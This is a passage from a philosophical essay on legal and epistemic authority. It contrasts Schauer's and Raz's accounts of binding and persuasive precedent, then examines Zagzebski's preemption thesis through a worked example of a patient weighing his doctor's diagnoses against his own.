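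Tripkovic (2014), in *Judicial Comparativism and Legal Positivism*, likewise calls foreign law a "facultative theoretical authority", meaning an optional one. In *Reasoning with persuasive precedent*, Joaquín Reyes Barros argues that Schauer's account leaves no room for theoretical authority in law, and so cannot explain one of the main things persuasive authorities do, which is to give later courts reasons to distinguish their case from earlier ones. He would treat persuasive authorities as theoretical authorities that provide practical reasons.

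If the Tenth Circuit judge rejects a well-known Second Circuit ruling on insider trading, people will expect her to explain how her case differs or where the Second Circuit went wrong. Nobody expects her to explain why she didn't use a source that was merely available, such as a law review article she never read, so "optional" describes the ruling poorly once she knows about it. But Reyes Barros's complaint about theoretical authority seems too strong, because Schauer's comparison with an expert witness already describes that kind of authority. Schauer also saw that ignoring the Second Circuit in a securities case would cause surprise or disapproval, and that the stronger this reaction is, the closer an optional source comes to being mandatory.

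The Tenth Circuit can choose whether to adopt the Second Circuit's view, but once it does so in a published decision, federal trial judges in Denver must follow it, even if they think the Second Circuit was wrong.

### Counting courts and countries

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before age eighteen. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion mentioned the "virtual unanimity" of other countries and the "overwhelming weight of international opinion". Defenders of such citations often call them harmless, since foreign law can only persuade American courts, not bind them.

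Schauer replied that Kennedy used the language of authority rather than persuasion. Kennedy relied on the fact that other countries had rejected the practice, whatever their reasons, and did not describe the foreign judges' reasoning at all. Schauer found the same language in ordinary American cases, where judges cite the "weight of judicial opinion", the "consensus of the courts" or what "most courts have held". They seem less often to write that another court's reasoning persuaded them. Schauer concedes that nobody could work out how often judges use each kind of language, and he gives only a few cases for each phrase.

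The phrases are good evidence that judges often care how many other courts agree with them, but weaker evidence of why. A judge might join the majority because she wants companies to face the same rule in every state. The other decisions would then merely trigger a substantive reason, as the rise in postage gave Ruth a new reason to use email. She might instead think that twenty courts are less likely than one to be mistaken. That gives the decisions weight because of their source, but how much depends on whether the courts thought independently. If nineteen of them copied the first, she has learned little from those nineteen. Schauer suspects that Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in *Roper*, regarded international opinion as a product of groupthink.

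Scalia also complained that the Court cites foreign opinion only when it agrees with that opinion. Doyle counts this selection bias as a reason for caution, though he thinks judges can legitimately learn from foreign cases about the meaning of their own constitution. In *The law of the land*, Neil Duxbury concludes that courts have no obligation to refer to foreign precedents unless some convention incorporates them, but that treating them as persuasive authority is not unprincipled. In Schauer's view, the objectors were objecting to the influence of foreign sources, and they understood, as the defenders did not, that a source can influence a decision without being mandatory or conclusive.

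The influence of foreign law is hard to measure. Doyle reports that the English judge Stephen Sedley knew of no judge anywhere who had decided a case differently because of persuasive authority from abroad. Doyle thinks this observation, if correct, undermines Waldron's account. But a source with little weight changes the result only when the other reasons are nearly equal, and even then a judge may not notice or admit it. Kennedy wrote that foreign opinion confirmed the Court's decision but did not control it, which is compatible with giving it weight. Schauer did not claim that such sources usually determine the outcome.

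Griffin (2018), in *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority*, argues that legal authority varies along a continuum, which the usual division into binding and nonbinding sources obscures. Bruhl, who examines how the US Supreme Court uses lower-court decisions, notes that some of its opinions treat even the views of lower courts as having a degree of authority. The legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik, whom Shecaira quotes at the start of his doctoral thesis, observed that a dissertation gains in authority "the moment its author becomes a professor of law". The text is the same, so the added authority must come from the author's new position.

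The weakest form of authority that Schauer describes is citing a source for "some support". Suppose ten courts have considered whether a landlord must clear snow from a shared path. Nine say no, one says yes, and a lawyer whose client slipped on the path cites the one. The citation makes her argument slightly more plausible than it would be if no court had ever accepted it, but doesn't show that the argument is probably right. A judge can recognise this support without reading the other court's reasons. Schauer compares the citation to a favourite line of the humorist Dave Barry, "I am not making this up". It is also a little like evidence in a trial, which can be relevant without making a conclusion more likely than not. If lawyers can find one supporting case for almost any proposition, though, requiring some support will hardly limit what they can argue.

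### Precedents that make the law

Cardozo's opinion gives Judge Walsh more than evidence of what the law is. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond explains the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. An earlier decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it give good reason to believe it was correct. In his notes, Lamond mentions appeal judges' experience, the size of their benches and the time they have to consider a case. Some legal systems officially give earlier decisions only this kind of authority. Lawyers there may cite them, but judges must justify their own decisions by legislation or other legal materials.

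A precedent in a common law system, such as New York's or England's, has practical authority over what the law is. Later courts must follow the decision because it partly makes the law they have to apply. The difference resembles the one between Owen the lawyer and Owen the manager. If the Second Circuit has misread a securities statute, a Tenth Circuit judge who trusted it has made a mistake about the law. But New York consumers can now sue without privity even if Cardozo misread the law as it stood in 1915.

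Lamond argues that a legal system could require judges to follow correct precedents and still let them disregard mistaken ones. Common lawyers often assume that precedents must bind even when they are wrong, because a duty to follow only correct decisions would tell judges to do what they had to do anyway. But the law sometimes leaves a question open, so that either answer would be legally acceptable. A court that picks one changes the law without making a mistake, just as Helen made the fifth of the month the right day to pay by choosing it. Requiring later judges to follow that choice gives them a duty they did not already have. The common law doctrine is stricter, since errors bind too, though some courts have a limited power to overrule them.

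A later court need not follow an otherwise binding decision if the judges who made it overlooked a precedent that bound them. This exception for one kind of error fits Raz's distinction between clear and great mistakes, because a judge can discover the omission by checking which cases the earlier court considered, without going through its reasoning again.

Finding out what a court decided is often harder than it was with Edith's award. In 1932, the House of Lords allowed a woman to sue a ginger beer manufacturer even though she had no contract with it. She had become ill after drinking from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling might cover only drinks, or anything people consume, or any article that could hurt someone if its maker was careless. *MacPherson* was about a car, and Judge Walsh has to decide whether it covers stoves. Lamond says that judges look to the earlier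 court's reasoning to decide how broadly its ruling applies, and that even an explicit statement of the ruling does not bind them word for word.

Walsh cannot overrule *MacPherson*, but he may be able to distinguish it. Suppose the woman had removed the stove's safety valve. Walsh could rule that a manufacturer is not liable to a buyer with whom it has no contract *if the buyer has altered the product*. Lamond explains that a ruling like this must keep all the conditions of the earlier one, add at least one more, and still support the earlier result. Walsh's ruling meets these requirements because MacPherson had not tampered with his wheel. But if Walsh finds the valve important mainly because he dislikes Cardozo's rule, he is relying on a reason that the precedent was meant to replace, much as Nora did when she considered reading "the repair" to exclude the pump.

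Precedents also affect cases that they do not cover. Suppose someone buys a house from its first owner, the roof falls in, and the buyer sues the builder. *MacPherson* doesn't cover houses, but the buyer's lawyer will certainly argue from it by analogy. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, explains this by requiring a judge to treat the precedent's holding as true within its scope and, for the purpose of deciding the case, to adjust her other beliefs to fit the assumption that it is true. Without that assumption, the judge might think there is only a 20 percent chance that builders are liable to later owners, largely because she thinks manufacturers, too, are liable only to people they have a contract with. If she assumes that manufacturers can be liable without a contract, she might put the chance for builders at 70 percent, and on Capps's view she should use that figure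 to decide the case.

On Raz's view, Frank cannot claim Edith's authority for the inference that every future Sunday was worth £100. If Capps is right, judges are obliged to draw much like that kind of inference from a precedent. A precedent's authority outside its scope would then work quite differently from preemption. When a judge reasons about builders, *MacPherson* changes one of her assumptions but does not replace her reasons, and she still has to work out the rest.

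### An authority that can lose

Schauer thinks binding authority gives a judge a duty that can be overridden, whereas people usually take "binding" to mean that the judge has no choice. Similarly, he has a duty to teach his class on time, and still has it when a sick relative needs him more. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had murdered a man whose will left him property, and New York's law on wills seemed plainly to entitle him to it. The court refused to let him inherit. As Schauer reads such cases, the statute applied and had authority, but justice outweighed it.

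If an authority can be overridden, we need a way to distinguish it from no authority at all. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, quotes a test that Schauer proposed the year before *Authority and Authorities*. Under this test, judges have a duty to follow precedent only if they need a better reason to depart from a decision than their belief that it is mistaken. Suppose a supreme court rates its old decisions from 0 for correct to 10 for disastrous. If it abandons every decision rated above 0, precedent makes no difference. If it abandons only those rated above 6, it keeps a decision rated 4 even though every judge thinks it is wrong. Many appeal courts use a similar threshold, overruling themselves only when an earlier decision was "clearly" or "plainly" wrong.

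Schauer doubted that precedent constrained the US Supreme Court very often. He relied partly on studies by political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who found that the justices' ideologies influenced their votes more than precedent did. Edmundson thinks he exaggerated. A precedent can be among a judge's reasons even when she would have voted the same way without it. Judges also have no settled opinion on many technical questions. A precedent saves them from having to form one, so it can preempt their reasoning before they have done any.

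An authority that can be overridden can still preempt, depending on which reasons can override it. If a precedent is only a weighty reason, like the first version of Owen's order to Ruth, enough ordinary objections will outweigh it. If it excludes objections such as higher prices and longer trials, a judge may not depart from it because of them, however many there are. She could still depart from it for a reason it does not exclude, such as preventing a murderer from profiting from his crime.

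So an authority can be defeated and still preempt, provided that it loses to reasons it did not replace. On Raz's account, even a valid order excludes only some reasons, so he did not need to treat legitimate practical authority as absolute, which is how Doyle describes it. Schauer leaves open which model fits the courts. He says that an authority can lose to other authorities or to "outweighing reasons of other kinds". For him, a source is authoritative if it gives someone a content-independent reason, whether or not it excludes other reasons. His concept of authority therefore covers everything that Raz's does, as well as source-based weight.

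### Rules that knowingly allow mistakes

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, explained why a higher court might want judges and officials to ignore good reasons. He wrote *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions* (2026) for a conference in memory of Schauer, who died in 2024. In his example, people apply for permits to demonstrate in a park. A local official decides each application, and a supreme court can review the decisions but doesn't have time for all of them.

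Suppose that officials who consider everything decide 200 out of 1,000 applications differently from how the court would. The court notices that they often go wrong when predicting trouble from hostile onlookers, so it tells them to ignore that risk. The risk is relevant, and the court would consider it if it were deciding for itself, so the new rule causes 50 new mistakes. But it prevents 130 others, and the total falls to 120. Tushnet calls a rule like this a second-order reason because it screens out first-order reasons that bear on the decision.

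Schauer distinguishes this from Raz's account, which he reads as relying on the authority being better at judging how much the excluded reasons matter. The court in his example doesn't have to believe that it has better judgment than the officials. A "mistake" is only a decision that the court would have made differently, and people acting in good faith can disagree about how much a demonstration matters.

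The difficulty comes when one of the 50 fresh mistakes reaches the court. An official followed the rule and issued a permit, but the judges can see that, all things considered, she should have refused it. They could create an exception, but officials may misapply it or invent their own by analogy, and after enough exceptions they will be back to considering everything. To protect the rule, the court could instead uphold a decision it thinks is wrong. Tushnet reads Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) as an example. Kennedy voted to overturn a man's conviction for burning the American flag even though he disliked the result. Tushnet thinks that doing this regularly would take "nerves of steel", and that most judges don't have them. He admits that this is only his intuition, but it leads him to conclude that the argument for such rules is sound and that courts probably can't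 stick to them.

This is the gap between making a rule and following it, except that the court now does both. The council that put up Nora's "Don't Walk" sign never had to obey it at the empty crossing, but a supreme court has to decide the cases in which its own rule gives the wrong result. Tushnet's argument is also better at explaining why New York's highest court would want Judge Walsh to follow *MacPherson* than why Walsh should follow it. Walsh does have some reasons to obey that Nora lacked. He accepted a post in a hierarchy of courts, and if he rules for the stove manufacturer, the woman will appeal and win, after both sides have paid for another hearing.

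### What each judge would do with a bad opinion

We can classify the three cases by asking what the judges would do if they found the source's reasoning poor. Walsh finds Cardozo's reasoning in *MacPherson* poor but follows the decision anyway. The decision replaces his own reasons about whether consumers should need a contract to sue, though he may still consider whether the missing valve makes this case different.

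The justices in the *Roper* majority had their own grounds for the decision, including the immaturity of adolescents and the number of American states that had already rejected the juvenile death penalty. The practice of other countries added source-based weight to these grounds without replacing them. If some of those countries had abolished the penalty for poor reasons, their example would have been weaker evidence, but Kennedy could still have cited their agreement.

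The Second Circuit's rulings can count in any of the three ways, depending on how the judge in Denver uses them. If she follows a ruling even though she suspects it is wrong, it replaces her own reading of the statute for as long as she trusts the Second Circuit more than herself. If she treats it as one strong consideration among several, it has source-based weight. If she studies the opinion until she understands why it is right, its reasoning has convinced her, and which court wrote it doesn't affect her decision.

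None of Schauer's three cases is purely one of convincing. The New Jersey judge comes closest, if Cardozo's arguments alone changed her mind. Readers may not be able to tell from her opinion whether they did, because she would cite *MacPherson* either way. Schauer would expect a judge persuaded by another court to set out that court's reasoning and explain why it convinced her. Her argument would then be complete even without Cardozo's name, but if she has written only that New York's highest court has abandoned privity, she has given no argument apart from that court's authority.

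## A doctor's diagnosis: replacing one's own evidence or adding to it

Judge Walsh can apply Cardozo's ruling while still believing that Cardozo was wrong. Patients cannot use a diagnosis in quite the same way, because the doctor is telling them what to believe before anyone decides what to do.

Frank gets a rash on his hands about five times a year. It is always either an allergic reaction to something he has handled, which needs a steroid cream, or an infection, which needs antibiotics. This time he thinks it is an allergy, because his hands itch and he used descaler yesterday. His doctor, Dr Shah, examines his hands and says it is an infection. Frank can let her diagnosis replace his own reasons, or he can add it to them as a weighty piece of evidence. Philosophers call the second policy the total evidence view.

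The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends the first. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), a reply to objections to her 2012 book, she restates her preemption thesis. If an authority believes something, that gives other people a reason to believe it too, and this new reason takes the place of whatever reasons they already had for or against it. She modelled the thesis on Raz's account of authority over action and adapted his test for who has authority. Dr Shah passes if Frank judges, as carefully as he can, that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out himself. In a second version, he asks which of these two methods would give him a belief more likely to survive his own careful reflection.

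Raz thought his account extended to belief. In a passage that McMyler (2014) quotes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Raz wrote that people don't benefit from expert advice unless they let it preempt their own assessment of the evidence.

On Zagzebski's view, a patient who replaces his own reasons with a doctor's word still has those reasons but stops using them to answer the question. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, contrasts this with replacing her winter coat, when she throws out the old one. The patient stops using even those reasons that support the doctor's diagnosis. If Frank had already suspected an infection because the skin felt warm, Zagzebski would still have him believe it on Dr Shah's word alone. Edith's award was less demanding, since Nora could still pay it partly because she saw that Frank had needed to buy a pump.

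### A hundred rashes

Zagzebski's main argument is the track-record argument, which Raz used against merely giving an authority's view extra weight. Whenever Frank overrules Dr Shah, he relies on his own, worse judgment, so he can match her record only by deferring every time.

We can test this with numbers. Over twenty years Frank has had a hundred of these rashes. He wrote down his guess before each appointment, and a laboratory identified the true cause two weeks later. Dr Shah was right 90 times and Frank 70. Suppose the two causes are equally common, and each of them is as accurate with one cause as with the other. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so Frank is right 70 percent of the time whether or not Dr Shah is right.

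| | Frank right | Frank wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Dr Shah wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Frank and Dr Shah agree in 66 cases, and she is right in 63 of those, or about 95 percent. They disagree in 34, and she is right in 27, or about 79 percent. So if Frank has no other evidence and weighs her opinion correctly against his own, he will side with her every time and get 90 rashes right, the same number as he would by deferring.

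Raz's argument does succeed against somebody who weighs evidence badly. If Frank overrules her in ten of the 34 disagreements just because he feels stubborn, he will be wrong in about eight of them, and his total will fall to about 84. Raz assumed that a person in such cases would make mistakes at his usual rate, but Frank would do much worse, because a better judge disagrees with him in every one of them.

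Lackey reports that Zagzebski also relies on experiments in which rats outperform people. A light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People predict green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right in only 62.5 percent of trials (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats choose green every time and are right in 75 percent of trials. Zagzebski takes this as support for always following the better source. But somebody who weighed the evidence properly would also choose green every time, since green is more likely on every trial.

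Deferring and weighing therefore produce the same verdicts here, but with different levels of confidence, and that difference can save Frank money. Suppose a private laboratory will identify the cause the same day for £40, and the wrong treatment costs him £300 in lost work. If he relies only on Dr Shah's general record, he always sees a 10 percent chance of losing £300, an average loss of £30, so he never buys the test. If he also considers whether he agrees with her, the average loss is about £14 when they agree and £62 when they don't, so he buys the test whenever they disagree. Over the hundred rashes, he spends £1,360 on tests and loses £900 to the three mistakes they share, a total of £2,260, compared with £3,000 if he had let her ten mistakes stand.

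Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, draws a similar conclusion from work with Nicholas Shackel. A layperson who updates his confidence by the rules of probability after hearing an authority's opinion will not in general end up exactly as confident as the authority.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects the track-record argument for it. Raz's example was a decision about whether to sell some shares, where failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell. Belief allows a third option, so Frank can decline to believe either diagnosis. If he suspends judgment whenever he and Dr Shah disagree, he makes only three mistakes in 66 beliefs, a lower rate than hers.

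This caution loses Frank 27 true beliefs. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that Frank will do best if he suspends judgment when the expert does. But Dr Shah doesn't know what Frank wrote in his notebook, so she can't suspend judgment because of it. Zagzebski's better reply is that the right policy depends on how much someone hates falsehood compared with how much he loves truth. With these numbers, Frank should suspend judgment after a disagreement only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true one is good.

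### When doctor and patient make the same mistakes

Frank's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of Dr Shah's, because she relies partly on what he tells her. If he misremembers when the itching began, they may both get the diagnosis wrong. The next table keeps their records at 90 and 70 and varies only how often they are both wrong.

| Both wrong (out of 100) | They agree in | Dr Shah right when they agree | Dr Shah right when they disagree |
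|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 (independent) | 66 | 95% | 79% |
| 7.5 | 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 80 | 88% | 100% |

In every row, Frank should side with Dr Shah when they disagree, because the cases that only she gets right outnumber the cases that only he gets right by 20, the difference between their records. But the more mistakes they share, the less he learns from agreeing with her. When they share 7.5 mistakes, he learns nothing, because she is 90 percent likely to be right whether he agrees or not. He could then drop his own opinion, as Zagzebski recommends, without losing any information.

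If he also makes all ten of Dr Shah's mistakes, his agreement makes her diagnosis slightly less likely to be right. She is then wrong only when they both misdiagnose the same rash, so if he disagrees with her, he can be certain that she is right.

### Ten rashes caused by gloves

So far, Frank has had no way of telling when to trust himself. Suppose that ten of the hundred rashes began after he wore a particular brand of rubber gloves, which he never thought to mention to Dr Shah. He has learned to recognise these rashes and diagnoses them correctly 95 percent of the time, while Dr Shah is right about 90 percent of them, as she is with the rest. If he trusts himself on these ten and follows her on the other 90, he can expect 9.5 + 81 = 90.5 correct diagnoses, compared with 90 if he always defers to her.

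But he may be mistaken about the gloves. If he is no better at these cases than at any others, he gets seven of the ten right, and the total is 81 + 7 = 88. He could gain half a correct diagnosis or lose two, so he should trust his rule about gloves only if he is more than 80 percent sure that it works. Even a good record with the gloves would be weak evidence for that, because a person who is right 70 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten.

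The gloves are an example of the extra information that Quigley said Raz's argument leaves out, though they also support Raz's worry about people who think they know better. The obvious solution is for Frank to tell Dr Shah about the gloves, since she can probably use that information better than he can.

### Does the doctor's word defeat the patient's evidence?

If Frank's opinion gives him evidence that Dr Shah's does not, a policy of replacing it discards good evidence. Katherine Dormandy makes this objection about cases where the layperson already agrees with the expert. According to Jäger, she argues that an expert's opinion plus an independent reason supports a conclusion better than the opinion alone. If Frank and Dr Shah both suspect an infection and their errors are independent, he should be 95 percent confident. If he set his own reasons aside, he would be less confident than his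 evidence allows. Dormandy and Jäger also object that someone who already believes the right thing for a good reason would have to stop basing his belief on that reason.

Defenders of preemption answer that Dr Shah has probably considered Frank's reasons already, so he would be double-counting them if he added them to her diagnosis. Jäger replies that her finding a reason convincing is different from the reason itself, and can add support to it. This seems right. If Frank thinks warm skin is a sign of infection, and Dr Shah independently thinks so too, he has learned that he was right to think it mattered. He would count it twice only if he treated her diagnosis as though she hadn't relied on the warm skin.

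Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, defend a limited form of preemption with a different argument. An undercutting defeater is information that stops evidence from supporting a conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false. If Frank's thermometer reads 39°C and he then learns that it was lying on a radiator, the reading no longer gives him a reason to think he has a fever, though he may still have one. Constantin and Grundmann think an expert's opinion works like the information about the radiator. The doctor's diagnosis gives Frank a reason to believe he has an infection. It also gives him a reason to believe that someone has evaluated his own evidence better than he did, so he should stop relying on that evidence directly.

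This explains why Frank should stop using his reasons. It also sets a sensible limit, because Dr Shah can't have evaluated evidence that she doesn't have. If Frank told her about the itching, her diagnosis takes it into account, but it can't account for the gloves if she doesn't know about them.

Constantin and Grundmann's argument is flawed because a worse evaluation of the same evidence can still be useful. A careless proofreader who checks a page after a careful one will still catch some misprints the careful one missed. In the second table, Frank's opinion becomes worthless only when he and Dr Shah are both wrong in 7.5 cases, and Dr Shah could judge all of Frank's evidence better than Frank does without their mistakes overlapping that much. The argument therefore gives Frank a good reason to rely much less on his own reading of the rash, but not always a reason to ignore it.

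Experts also overlook things. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. Bocheński could not know whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan, which Jäger thinks may have been good.

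Constantin and Grundmann respond that some questions fall outside an expert's authority because the layperson can answer them at least as well. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. The layperson may then rely on her own eyes. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and *saw* the comet, even though the prediction was right. This is a small loss, because the astronomer would lose authority only over whether this comet is visible tonight, and nobody needs her to answer that any longer. Frank has a harder problem. Before he can treat a question as outside Dr Shah's authority, he has to know that he can answer it as well as she can, and he isn't sure he can do that with the question about the gloves.

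### Weighing like a student's final grade

Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, sees no need for preemption. He thinks deference should come in degrees because expertise does, and that working out how much to defer is as easy as calculating a student's final grade. Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident of something and you would have said 90 percent on the same evidence. If the expert's opinion should count twice as much as yours, your final confidence is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 83 percent. If it should count for only a tenth more than yours, the answer is about 85 percent. The same calculation can include several experts of different quality.

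Preemption does not come in degrees. Zagzebski says that a small advantage is not enough to make someone an authority, and Jäger suggests that nobody who is right 78 percent of the time would normally defer to someone who is right 80 percent of the time. But then, at some point between a small advantage and a large one for the doctor, the patient is supposed to switch from using all of his own reasoning to using none of it. Dougherty sees no reason for such a jump.

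Dougherty's formula is limited because an average always lies between the opinions that go into it. Suppose Dr Shah is 90 percent sure of an infection and Frank is 70 percent sure. Giving Dr Shah's opinion twice the weight of Frank's raises Frank's confidence to about 83 percent. But if their opinions came from independent evidence, their agreement should raise it to about 95 percent. Averaging suits Dougherty's own example better, since there two people judge the same evidence and differ over how strong it is.

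Dougherty allows two exceptions. One is for a person who is certain that he has no idea what he is doing, though Dougherty doubts that anyone should be completely certain of this. The other is for a person who hasn't started thinking about the question and learns that someone else is so much better placed to answer it that thinking it through would be a waste of time. If Frank had never had a rash before, he would have no notebook and little reason to start one. Dougherty suspects that cases of this second kind make preemption look attractive, and that people mistake a practical reason not to investigate for a reason to disregard what they have already learned.

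That diagnosis is plausible, but bias is another reason to favor preemption, as it was in the arbitrator's case. Lackey, though a critic of preemption, describes someone who knows she is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. If she weighs her colleague's view of a remark against her own impressions, sexist assumptions may affect the weighing too. Frank has a similar problem if an infection would keep him out of café kitchens for a week. He would like the rash to be an allergy, so he may give the itching too much weight. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly gets 90 rashes right, but Frank may weigh it more like the stubborn patient who gets 84. Always deferring on the diagnosis could therefore be better for him, even though it wastes some evidence.

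### Whether an expert can command belief

Nora could pay Edith's £950 while believing that she owed only £850. Frank could act similarly by taking the antibiotics while thinking that all the evidence, including Dr Shah's opinion, points to an allergy. But it is much harder to see how he could think this and still believe that he has an infection.

McMyler tentatively concludes that Raz's kind of preemption makes no sense for belief. Declining to act on a reason is something a person can do, so there can be reasons for doing it. But a reason for belief has to bear on whether something is true. Whether Frank should base his belief on the itching is a different question from whether he has an infection. If he wants to stop using the itching as evidence because he is tired of thinking about it, that is a practical reason and has no bearing on whether his hands are infected.

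Constantin and Grundmann's version avoids this problem. Whether itching is a good guide to the cause of a rash *is* a question about what is true, and Dr Shah's opinion bears on it. An undercutting defeater changes what Frank's evidence supports, so he doesn't have to ignore evidence he still thinks is good. The drawback is that preemption of belief becomes a special result of weighing evidence, and does not exclude evidence the way an order excludes reasons for acting.

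McMyler also questions whether experts have a normative power over belief, a power to change what other people ought to believe, as a manager can change what an employee ought to do. People exercise such powers by doing something, such as giving an order. But Zagzebski allows somebody's belief to have authority even if they never express it. In one of her examples, she looks for a lecture room by following people she knows are going to the lecture. McMyler replies that these people haven't told her anything. He compares following them to copying a neighbour's gardening, which he says isn't obeying the neighbour. Dr Shah comes closer to exercising a power when she *tells* Frank that he has an infection.

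Keren thinks the doctor does have a power, but a more modest one than a manager's. Like Owen the lawyer, the doctor can only pass on reasons she already has. Keren still holds that an expert's word can make it irresponsible for a layperson to form an opinion by weighing the evidence himself.

He supports this by considering which complaints are fair. If Dr Shah says, "Trust me, it's an infection," and Frank believes her without weighing his own evidence, she can't then criticise him for failing to weigh it. If she had only shown him a laboratory report, she could have criticised him for not considering his other evidence before making up his mind. In *Trust and belief*, Keren (2014) extends the point to trust in general, arguing that reasons to trust someone are preemptive. People who trust a babysitter, for example, see a reason not to put cameras around the house.

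Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that a person can be less cautious without giving up all caution. Doctors seem to agree, since many will arrange a second opinion without taking offence. Keren's observation identifies something Dr Shah could reasonably complain about, but it doesn't show that Frank would be wrong to spend £40 on a test, or that doing so would make him less likely to believe the truth.

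A thermometer illustrates the difference between reliability and authority. Zagzebski says her account covers thermometers and satellite navigation, and Frank might well let a thermometer's reading replace his own impression of whether he is hot. But McMyler points out that nobody submits to a thermometer. Drawing on Zagzebski's own discussion of testimony, he suggests that a person who tells others something takes on part of the responsibility for their belief. If Dr Shah is careless and Frank believes her, he can hold her to account, which he can't do with a thermometer. Zagzebski accepted that this personal element matters and that the power to give preemptive reasons is not enough for authority in its most interesting sense.

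### Believing the diagnosis and understanding it

If Frank stops weighing the evidence and writes down whatever Dr Shah says, 90 in every hundred of his beliefs will be true, but he will understand no more about his hands than he did twenty years ago. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger objects to this "Hobbesian" picture of authority, in which the authority's word replaces everything the other person thought.

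He contrasts it with a Socratic authority, who may not supply any answers but helps people see how their own reasons fit together. Good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than discard their reasons and copy down the right conclusion. Dr Shah might tell Frank that itching is also common with infections, and that a rash that stops neatly at the wrist is better evidence of a glove allergy. To benefit from this, Frank has to reconsider his old reasons and weigh them differently, which preemption rules out when he is forming a belief.

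A defender of preemption can say that Frank may defer about today's rash and study rashes afterwards. That works as long as he can think about his reasons without letting them affect what he believes. Dougherty finds it mysterious how anyone could look a reason "square in the face" and remain unmoved. In any case, how much understanding matters depends on the illness. A patient with appendicitis mainly needs the right diagnosis, but Frank needs to learn about his hands because he will spend most of his life managing them without a doctor in the room.

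### Absurd advice and corrupt experts

Some advice is so bad that deferring to it seems irrational. Lackey imagines that she regards her pastor as an authority on morality and that he tells her women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this. But if his word replaces her evidence, she has no grounds left for rejecting his claim, and it becomes rational for her to believe him.

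The natural response is that the pastor's remark shows he is not an authority. Zagzebski makes a similar point about a doctor who used to give sensible advice but now tells her patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. But the patient has to use what he already believes about pills to see that the number is absurd, and those beliefs seem to be among the reasons the doctor's word was supposed to replace.

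Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, warns against using outrageousness as the test for rejecting an expert's judgment, because some outrageous judgments are true and laypeople should accept them. A patient who had never heard of vaccination might reasonably be appalled if a doctor proposed to protect him from a disease by giving him some of it. As Jäger describes Grundmann's solution, laypeople can use evidence that doesn't depend on knowing the expert's field. They can check whether other experts disagree with her, whether she contradicts herself, or whether her claim implies something false in another field. The patient with the pills could ask a pharmacist. He could also calculate that swallowing the daily dose at one pill every ten seconds would take over eleven hours.

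These checks are useful, but people who grow up among fanatics may not have them. Lackey's other objection concerns a woman raised among white supremacists. She judges, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what they tell her. She judges this using beliefs her community gave her, so by Zagzebski's test their authority is justified for her. Jäger notes that this is a problem only if authority depends on what the believer thinks. If an authority must actually know more than the people who defer to it, the racists aren't authorities. But he admits that in a thoroughly corrupted society the logic may be consistent and there may be no dissenting experts to consult. An outsider can use his definition to see that the racists have no authority, but she has no way to find this out from inside her community. The total evidence view helps her only if she has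 some good evidence of her own.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey (2021) raises a different problem, that real experts can abuse people's trust. Larry Nassar, a doctor for USA Gymnastics, used his position to sexually abuse at least 265 girls and young women. He was a qualified physician, so his patients had not mistaken a quack for a doctor.

If such a doctor calls what he is doing treatment, his patient's sense that something is wrong is evidence about whether the treatment is proper, where he claims to know better, and about whether he is honest, where he should have no authority. A defender of preemption can try to exclude that evidence from the first question and keep it for the second. But a frightened patient who has learned to discount her feelings about the treatment is likely to discount them about his honesty too. Being right about a diagnosis also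 doesn't give a doctor the right to do anything to the patient's body, and she can refuse to let him touch her even if she believes everything he says about her injury.

### Recognising an expert

Both sides of the debate require Frank to judge that Dr Shah is reliable, even though he can't check her reasoning. It isn't enough for her to be more reliable than he is. Keren imagines ignorant Al, who knows that he is very likely to be wrong about a question and that a student, Sue, is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Suppose Al has to pick one disease from a list of twenty, and would be right 5 percent of the time by himself and 10 percent of the time by following Sue. If forced to bet, he should follow her, but he shouldn't *believe* her, since she is wrong nine times out of ten. Keren concludes that a layperson needs grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons for her belief,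 even if he doesn't know what those reasons are.

Frank's best grounds for trusting Dr Shah are results he can see for himself. He can tell whether the cream worked, even if he can't tell whether she interpreted a patch of skin correctly. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who says that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that morality lacks one. Medicine often has such a check, but it is imperfect because many rashes clear up with or without treatment. Frank's laboratory results are therefore better evidence than his memory of feeling better.

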